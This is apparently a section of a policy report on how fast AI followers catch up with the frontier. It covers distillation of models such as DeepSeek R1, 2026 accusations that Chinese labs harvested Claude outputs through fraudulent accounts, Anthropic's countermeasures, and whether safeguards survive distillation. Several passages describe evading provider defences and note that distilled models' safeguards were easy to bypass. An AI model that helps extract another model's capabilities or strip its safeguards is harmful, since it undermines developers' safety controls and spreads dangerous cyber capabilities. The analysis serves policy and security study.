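Which text the competitor can see matters a great deal. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, while the reasoning behind it may run to thousands of tokens. OpenAI had already hidden o1's chains of thought, and Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects suggests in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Google probably began hiding its Gemini models' reasoning because it feared distillation.

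### Imitation compared with trial and error

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model finishes its whole answer before it earns a reward. A reward for being right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer was, and does not show which step failed. On a problem that the model hardly ever solves, it usually learns nothing at all. Take DeepSeek's groups of sixteen answers, and suppose that the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is

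1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The other 98.4% of groups teach the model nothing, and on average it must write a thousand answers to find one success.

A student model that trains on a teacher's worked solution doesn't have to search for one itself. If the solution is 5,000 tokens long, the student gets 5,000 targets from a single example, including the step it would almost never have found alone. Training also takes less compute, because the student processes one solution instead of generating hundreds of failed ones. According to the Hindustan Times, American developers now devote more than half of their computing resources to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A competitor that collects the resulting answers pays for the text but not for the search that produced it.

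A student model trained on a teacher's solutions learns how to continue from the teacher's steps, but it will make mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and its training data contains few examples of how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice with its own mistakes. Epoch, citing Lambert, thinks a follower still needs large-scale reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, and so has to build the practice environments and pay for the training.

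Copying a teacher model also provides no way to detect the teacher's errors. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other firms' models. According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, reported by the Hindustan Times, he said that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap with the frontier and would make it difficult to move ahead. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind because of this policy. His admission is some evidence that distillation works, although the policy is also a convenient explanation for having weaker models.

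### Results from R1's students

DeepSeek tested distillation on some of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. It trained them on the roughly 800,000 examples that it had also used for R1. Epoch AI gives these scores for R1 and four of the students:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
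| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it did little better than the score of about 25% expected from guessing.

Scores on the MATH benchmark understate the gap between the students and R1. Most of the problems are easy for all five models, so their scores are all close to the maximum. The 7-billion-parameter student trails R1 by only 4.5 points but gets 2.7 times as many problems wrong.

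AIME problems need longer solutions, which probably explains why small student models do so much worse on them. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its errors, it completes a hundred-step solution 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds only 13% of the time. A small loss of reliability per step therefore lowers accuracy much more on long problems than on short ones.

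GPQA also requires scientific knowledge. R1 has 671 billion parameters in which to store facts, about twenty times as many as its largest student here. The 800,000 examples could not contain all the chemistry and physics that R1 learned from trillions of tokens. This would explain why the largest student's biggest shortfall is on GPQA, where it trails R1 by 9.4 points.

The table doesn't show how well the Qwen models did before distillation, so it is unclear how much they learned from R1 and how much they already knew. The Hindustan Times reports a before-and-after comparison from a conference paper, in which a small DeepSeek-trained model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The gain is large, but it is for one model and one subject.

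### How much compute distillation saves

On GPQA, the student models did as well as models that had used several times as much compute in their initial training. On MATH, they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much. Epoch was suspicious of such a large difference between the two tests and looked for distilled models that had kept a broad range of abilities.

Epoch found two imperfect examples of savings from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so Epoch treats a factor of six as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. The second example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people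 preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test recall of facts. It isn't clear how these savings in data and parameters convert into savings in compute.

Epoch tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold. It doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold, which is roughly the leaders' compute advantage over the Chinese developers it studied. If the true figure were fourfold, a company with a tenth of a leader's compute could do about as well as one with 40% of it, which would be a big help but still leave the company well short of the leader.

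The amount of text required is surprisingly small. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, which is 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 32-billion-parameter student would need

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

to go through that text once, or about 0.02% of Epoch's estimate for R1. But the student had already had its own expensive initial training, which somebody else paid for.

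Epoch also cautions that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other tasks, because developers choose training examples that resemble the tests. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. It also notes that leaders can keep their strongest models private or sell them only to selected customers. Distillation can then bring a follower close to the best publicly available models while the leaders' best models are further ahead.

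### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and both its terms and OpenAI's restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, OpenAI used the memo to accuse DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on the work of American labs.

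Eleven days later, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. According to Anthropic, all three concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

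Anthropic said that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and that distillers sometimes collect tasks for training their own models. A follower can therefore use a rival's model to make its own trial and error cheaper, as well as to avoid it through imitation.

In September Anthropic followed this with much larger numbers, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five:

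| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges over five months. The rows are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day. If Alibaba was active for all three months, it averaged about 1.6 million a day, so DeepSeek ran at roughly half Alibaba's daily rate, although its total was a twelfth of Alibaba's.

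The total also overstates the number of solutions that student models could copy. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure and training environments, a way to benefit from a rival's model without distilling it. The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, got or sought transcripts through intermediaries that resell access to Claude.

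The US government made its own accusations on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

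The agencies went further than Anthropic by describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the data collection. That is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but it does not show how much the data improved their models. Training the same model with and without the data would show this, but so far similar public experiments have used only small models.

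Some of the agencies' details are also hard to accept as written. They say the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 include Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All three came out after R1, and GPT-5 was released seven months later, in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both, but distilling these three models cannot explain how the company matched o1 in January 2025.

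The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report, published two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or stronger Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. Moonshot could have got Fable's answers through another company, or the agencies may have had information Anthropic lacked.

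### Replies and independent evidence

The Chinese government rejected the September claims as "unfounded accusations", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the newspaper that the claims were still contested, but that Washington was discovering that a model's outputs can transfer technology just as chips can.

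The two governments had already discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but had made no concrete commitments. Reuters reported this in November in an article that The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

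Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters when Anthropic repeated its accusations in October. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

For its November article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources do not depend on what American companies say about their competitors. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the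 answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.

These projects were open and modest in size. They confirm that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models and that Alibaba did so for its own models, but not that anyone ran the covert campaigns Anthropic describes. The government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

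Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much the practice matters. The US official said that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to settle this question before they restrict access to models.

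Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and the Hindustan Times reports a measurable resemblance to American models. This is weaker evidence of deliberate training on American models' outputs than it sounds, because the web now contains a lot of text that those models wrote. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data included such pages, and training on them could make a model resemble a rival even if its developers didn't intend it.

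The collection of rival models' outputs appears to have been real and very large, but its effect on the resulting models is uncertain. Epoch's estimate of a several-fold saving remains the most careful public one. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks that without distillation the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double.

### Anthropic's countermeasures

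On 12 October Anthropic announced new defences in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), and said early evidence suggested that the amount of data distillers harvested had fallen by 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on how reasoning moves between accounts, a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract it, and bans and usage limits for persistent offenders. Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks, so that failed attempts cost the distiller money.

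Only Anthropic has measured the effect of its new safeguards, and it can count only the extraction it detects on its own service. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports the company's claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This figure would miss a distiller using an undetected method, and the reduction would look larger if a distiller moved to another company's model. Anthropic says Zhipu had already moved some of its efforts to another American lab's model because it thought the safeguards there were weaker.

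Even if the numbers are right, a 90% cut may not be enough. Epoch estimated that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. A 90% cut would have left it with 10 billion, more than the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1, while a 99% cut would have left it with 1 billion. The comparison is rough, since there is more to learn from newer models and much of the text would be of little use, but it suggests that the difference between 90% and 99% could decide whether the defences work.

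Anthropic concedes several of these limits. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company expects people to keep looking for ways around its defences, has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new ones, and needs other developers and cloud companies to act as well. Anthropic says the defences mistakenly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. The Hindustan Times reports that they might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, a loss that a competitor short of money might not accept.

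The US agencies want companies to go further and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other options, including providing shallower reasoning and quietly sending suspects to a weaker model. These measures would make the data less valuable without alerting the distillers. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why.

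### Whether safeguards are copied too

Anthropic's main safety argument against distillation is that distilled models acquire the original model's capabilities without its safeguards. In February it said that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards, and by September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer.

A model trained on Claude's answers would probably lack some of Claude's safeguards. Classifiers that screen requests and checks on who is using an account, for example, are separate from Claude itself, so training on its answers cannot reproduce them. Claude's own tendency to refuse dangerous requests could transfer, but only if the training text included refusals. The new model learns to match the examples it sees, and a company that collects solutions to programming problems has little reason to keep the cases in which Claude declined to help.

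Distillation can improve a student model's capabilities in subjects that its training examples barely cover. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation from a frontier model helped a student move towards dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the examples contained little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on almost everything. Filtering dangerous topics out of a teacher's answers might therefore be less effective than hoped.

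The best test case is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says Zhipu developed partly by distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. According to The Tribune, a US government testing centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and found that it could build complete working exploits. Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, found in its own investigation that the model's safeguards were easy to bypass. Neither finding isolates the effect of distillation. For example, a model that Zhipu had trained entirely by itself might also have had weak safeguards.

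Safeguards on the teacher model seemed to limit what Zhipu could copy. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to collect cyber capabilities from Fable, gave up when Fable's protections degraded the results, and then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another lab's leading model. A leader that guards a dangerous skill well may therefore slow its spread, unless another model with the same skill is easier to copy.

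A follower can also add its own safeguards. DeepSeek's final round of training for R1 rewarded harmless answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude to write acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to steer its own models away from censored topics. Distillers evidently put effort into the behavior they care about. A distilled model's safety depends on what its developer chooses to add, so a follower that matches a safety-motivated lab's capabilities may still release a much more dangerous product.

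## How many months followers trail the frontier

Premise 1 depends on how long followers take to catch up, whether they copy a rival's answers or work out its methods themselves. Published estimates from late 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months. Much of the spread arises because the estimates are based on different skills and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

### Calculating a lag

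To calculate a lag, take the follower's score and look back for the first frontier model that scored at least as high. Let *s* be the follower's score, *t* its release date and *F(x)* the best score of any model released by date *x*. Then

lag = *t* − (the earliest date *x* on which *F(x)* ≥ *s*)

The gap in points compares the follower with the best model on the same day:

gap = *F(t)* − *s*

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0. The first leading model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or about five months. It was also 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model available on 20 April. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8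 points but did not change the 153-day lag.

If the frontier improves at a steady rate, a follower's lag is its capability gap divided by that rate. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gap of seven points is a lag of six months at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one.

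The answer also depends on when the lag is measured. Some estimates use the lag on the day the follower releases its model, when it is shortest. Others calculate each day how long ago the frontier passed the best follower, then average the results. The daily figure grows until a better follower arrives. For example, Kimi K2.6's five-month lag would have grown to more than six months by 28 May if nobody had released a better open-weight model.

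### Epoch's eight points and four months

The most commonly cited estimates come from Epoch AI and compare the best open-weight models with the best models of any kind. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. Its description of the method gives 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and an average gap of seven points. Individual lags vary a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of its day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini.

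In May 2026 Epoch found an average gap of eight points and a lag of four months for the period since January, compared with three months in its October estimate. But Epoch had changed its method. The October figure averages over capability levels, so it covers only levels that open-weight models had already reached, while the May figure averages over days. Four months is also well inside October's confidence interval, so the increase is weak evidence that followers were falling behind.

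The May figures seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain eight points, and even at 15 it would take more than six, so a four-month lag looks much too short.

How Epoch decides that a model has caught up explains most of this. ECI scores are uncertain because they come from a limited set of test results. Epoch measures this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of those results, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's score, then repeats the process many times. If the open-weight model outscores the model it is being compared with in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

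Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the difference between them is not statistically significant, even when the closed model is very probably better. For example, if Epoch makes 1,000 versions and the closed model scores higher in 940 of them and the open-weight model in 60, the open-weight model still counts as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

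At 14 points a year, those two months equal about 2.3 points, which is roughly how far short a follower can fall, on average, and still count as level. The remaining difference, between six months and almost seven, could come from rounding and uncertainty, since the confidence interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points and 7 points would correspond to six months.

Epoch's rule is reasonable if the goal is to avoid reporting a difference that might be noise. In the argument about contestability, however, it resolves every doubt in followers' favor. It also lets a model with few test results count as having caught up more easily, because its score is more uncertain. Six months is the better figure to compare with other estimates.

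### Public and private benchmarks

Epoch gives two reasons why even its own figures may be too low. Leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were some two months old. When CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are some of the scores:

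| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
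| PortBench (private) | rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is at the same time. Here the students are AI models. Model *i* has ability *θᵢ*, task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

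*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

This method improves on averaging percentages because it can use hard tasks to separate two models that both score close to 100% on easy ones, and it can put models that took different sets of tests on the same scale. CAISI also gave equal weight to five areas (cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. Giving more weight to mathematics and science, where V4 Pro nearly matched the leaders, would shorten the estimated lag.

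A comparison of open and closed models across 17 benchmarks also found that open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, the compilers set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model passed each one. The comparison has about 110 data points. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first decisions about which to keep, and the compilers checked its decisions and sometimes overruled them.

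Developers may leave test questions in the training data, as DeepSeek warned it might have done with R1. They can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and train on them with reinforcement learning. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this as easy to do. Either practice would make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is on unfamiliar work. Closed developers can do the same, so this explains the difference only if followers do it more.

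Faulty hosting could instead make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to the developer whose model they are testing, so they often use an open-weight model hosted by another company that promises not to keep the data. If that company runs the model badly, the model's score falls. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. That check could have missed a fault that appears only in long tasks, but hosting is unlikely to explain the difference between a lag of two months and one of eight.

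CAISI's table suggests another explanation, that the private benchmarks are harder. All three models score 90% or more on the mathematics and science tests shown, so those tests leave little room for a gap. V4 Pro was even further behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hacking benchmark than on PortBench, although CAISI built the hacking benchmark from challenges on a university's cybersecurity platform and doesn't list it among its uncontaminated tests. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score of 32% from a sample of the tasks.) So the contrast between public and private benchmarks probably reflects difficulty and subject as well as tuning.

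Followers take far longer to reach some capability levels than the averages suggest. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) examined WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. R1 had supposedly caught up with o1-preview after four months, but it did not match o1-preview on these tasks, and no open model had done so 11 months after o1-preview's release. An average of completed catch-ups excludes such cases until a follower succeeds.

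### Cyber capabilities

Governments pay particular attention to hacking because attackers can use an open-weight model without the monitoring that a company applies to its own service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is shorter than the one CAISI found for general capability. In the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

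The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems that need some technical background to ones that need more than ten years of experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

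For the second kind of test, UK AISI builds simulated computer networks and tells the model to break in. The attack on one of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. UK AISI regards the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or loses its way in a long task. Still, the result fits the worry that short tests make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

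In October 2026 Epoch AI made its own estimate, using a version of its index that covers only cyber tests. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch's research, the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The same list gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

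Epoch's October range is the upper part of UK AISI's July range, but the two organisations used different tests and models, so the difference doesn't show that the lag lengthened. Jumps in the cyber capability of frontier models are a better reason to expect it to lengthen. UK AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest it had ever seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and UK AISI warns that GLM-5.2's result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

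### Kimi K3 and the reports of a widening gap

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few weeks it seemed that the lag had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited results from Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. The blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that GPT-5.6 Sol was only seven days older than Kimi K3, and Fable 5 only 37 days older. Taken at face value, the benchmark results implied that Moonshot had caught up, but scaling01 disputed that conclusion.

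Hacking tests soon showed, however, that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the strongest American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off to measure what the models could do. On 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in Chrome into an attack, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leaders reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack once in ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, so it had moved the open-weight frontier forward.

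Experience with everyday work was also evidence against parity. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the set of benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues compiled, but they said their own firm still preferred Fable for its daily work. They attributed this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

By late November the rankings had changed too. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model, with 47, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Strong Western releases caused part of the drop. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Because of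 the new method, scores from July and November are not directly comparable.

The same article said that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if defences against distillation and tighter rules on renting chips held Chinese developers back. It did not say who calculated this forecast or how. The forecast started from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

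Other reports said the gap was closing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models' scores 6% below American ones in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is state-run and has an obvious interest in the result.

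A percentage gap in scores can shrink while the lag in months stays the same or grows. Suppose the leader scores 80% on a test and the follower scores 72%, which is 10% lower. A year later the leader scores 96% and the follower 92%, which is about 4% lower. The follower may be no closer in ability, since scores near the maximum hide differences, as they did for R1's students on MATH. On the November Intelligence Index, the best Chinese model scored 28% below the leader. That figure and China Daily's 3% are only seven weeks apart, and they differ mostly because the tests do.

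Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that followers are getting faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months. In the current era Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and they conclude that the time has halved with each era. But the trend rests on three cases and depends on which closed model is chosen as the target. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to pass it, which is much more than half of 8.5. The time taken to match an era's first model is also a poor measure of how far followers are behind the current frontier, since the leaders now release a new model every 51 days on average.

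The comparison of 17 benchmarks found instead that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown, on both public and private tests. These conflicting results do not establish whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

### Released and unreleased models

All these estimates measure how far followers are behind the public frontier, or at most behind models that outside testers have been allowed to examine. The lag between two companies' internal models is

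internal lag = public lag + *h*(leader) − *h*(follower)

where *h* is how long each company holds a finished model before releasing it. If both wait equally long, the public figure is correct. If the leader waits longer, the follower is further behind than it looks.

Developers can take months to release a model they have already trained or announced. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a follower's lag behind o3 is almost four months shorter if measured from the release instead of the announcement.

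Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access to it. In June it released Fable 5, a model in the same class, for general use. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5's release. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model that matches Fable 5 six months after Fable 5 came out, having finished it a month earlier. The public lag would be six months, but the developer would have finished its model almost nine months after Anthropic finished Mythos. The February date is an assumption, and companies keep improving a model between the end of its main training and its release, so this example only illustrates how much the two lags can differ.

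The calculation leaves out some models because Epoch gives an ECI score only to those with enough public test results. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, as unreleased and without a score. A restricted model can be missing for the same reason, even if it is well known in the field. Followers hold back models too, but Cloutier and colleagues accept that Anthropic and OpenAI may spend more time on safety testing than Moonshot and Zhipu do. Correcting for held-back models would therefore probably lengthen the estimated lag, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

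### The likely range, and which followers it describes

The evidence best supports a lag of six to eight months between the best open-weight models in 2026 and the public frontier. Epoch's strict comparison gives six months, and CAISI's tests of V4 Pro give eight. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts Chinese models six and a half months behind, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind. An estimate of four months is defensible for short, familiar tasks, as is ten months for unfamiliar ones. The lag behind the leaders' internal models is probably a few months longer.

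Even so, most of these figures describe either open-weight or Chinese models, while premise 1 is about followers. The groups overlap because Chinese companies have lately released most of the best open-weight models. But OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models, the open-weight model that drew level with the frontier in 2024 was Meta's, and Alibaba keeps its Qwen Max models closed. Some followers are neither Chinese nor open. Meta's closed Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scores 155.1 on the ECI, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 62 days earlier. Muse Spark's lag was two months by the same strict comparison that gave Kimi K2.6 a lag of five months.

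## How many developers can contest the lead

Meta and Moonshot are both fast followers, but premise 2 requires that many developers could take the lead or come very close to it. A developer's chance of doing so depends heavily on how much compute it can pay for.

### Why followers reach old levels while leaders stay ahead

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how falling costs of this kind affect developers with different budgets. In the model, a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. Hardware converts the money into *H*(*i*) operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance, *p*:

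*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

*H* improves as chips deliver more operations per dollar, and *A* improves as researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result.

A fixed level of performance therefore gets cheaper every year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys a better model every year, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the richest developer too.

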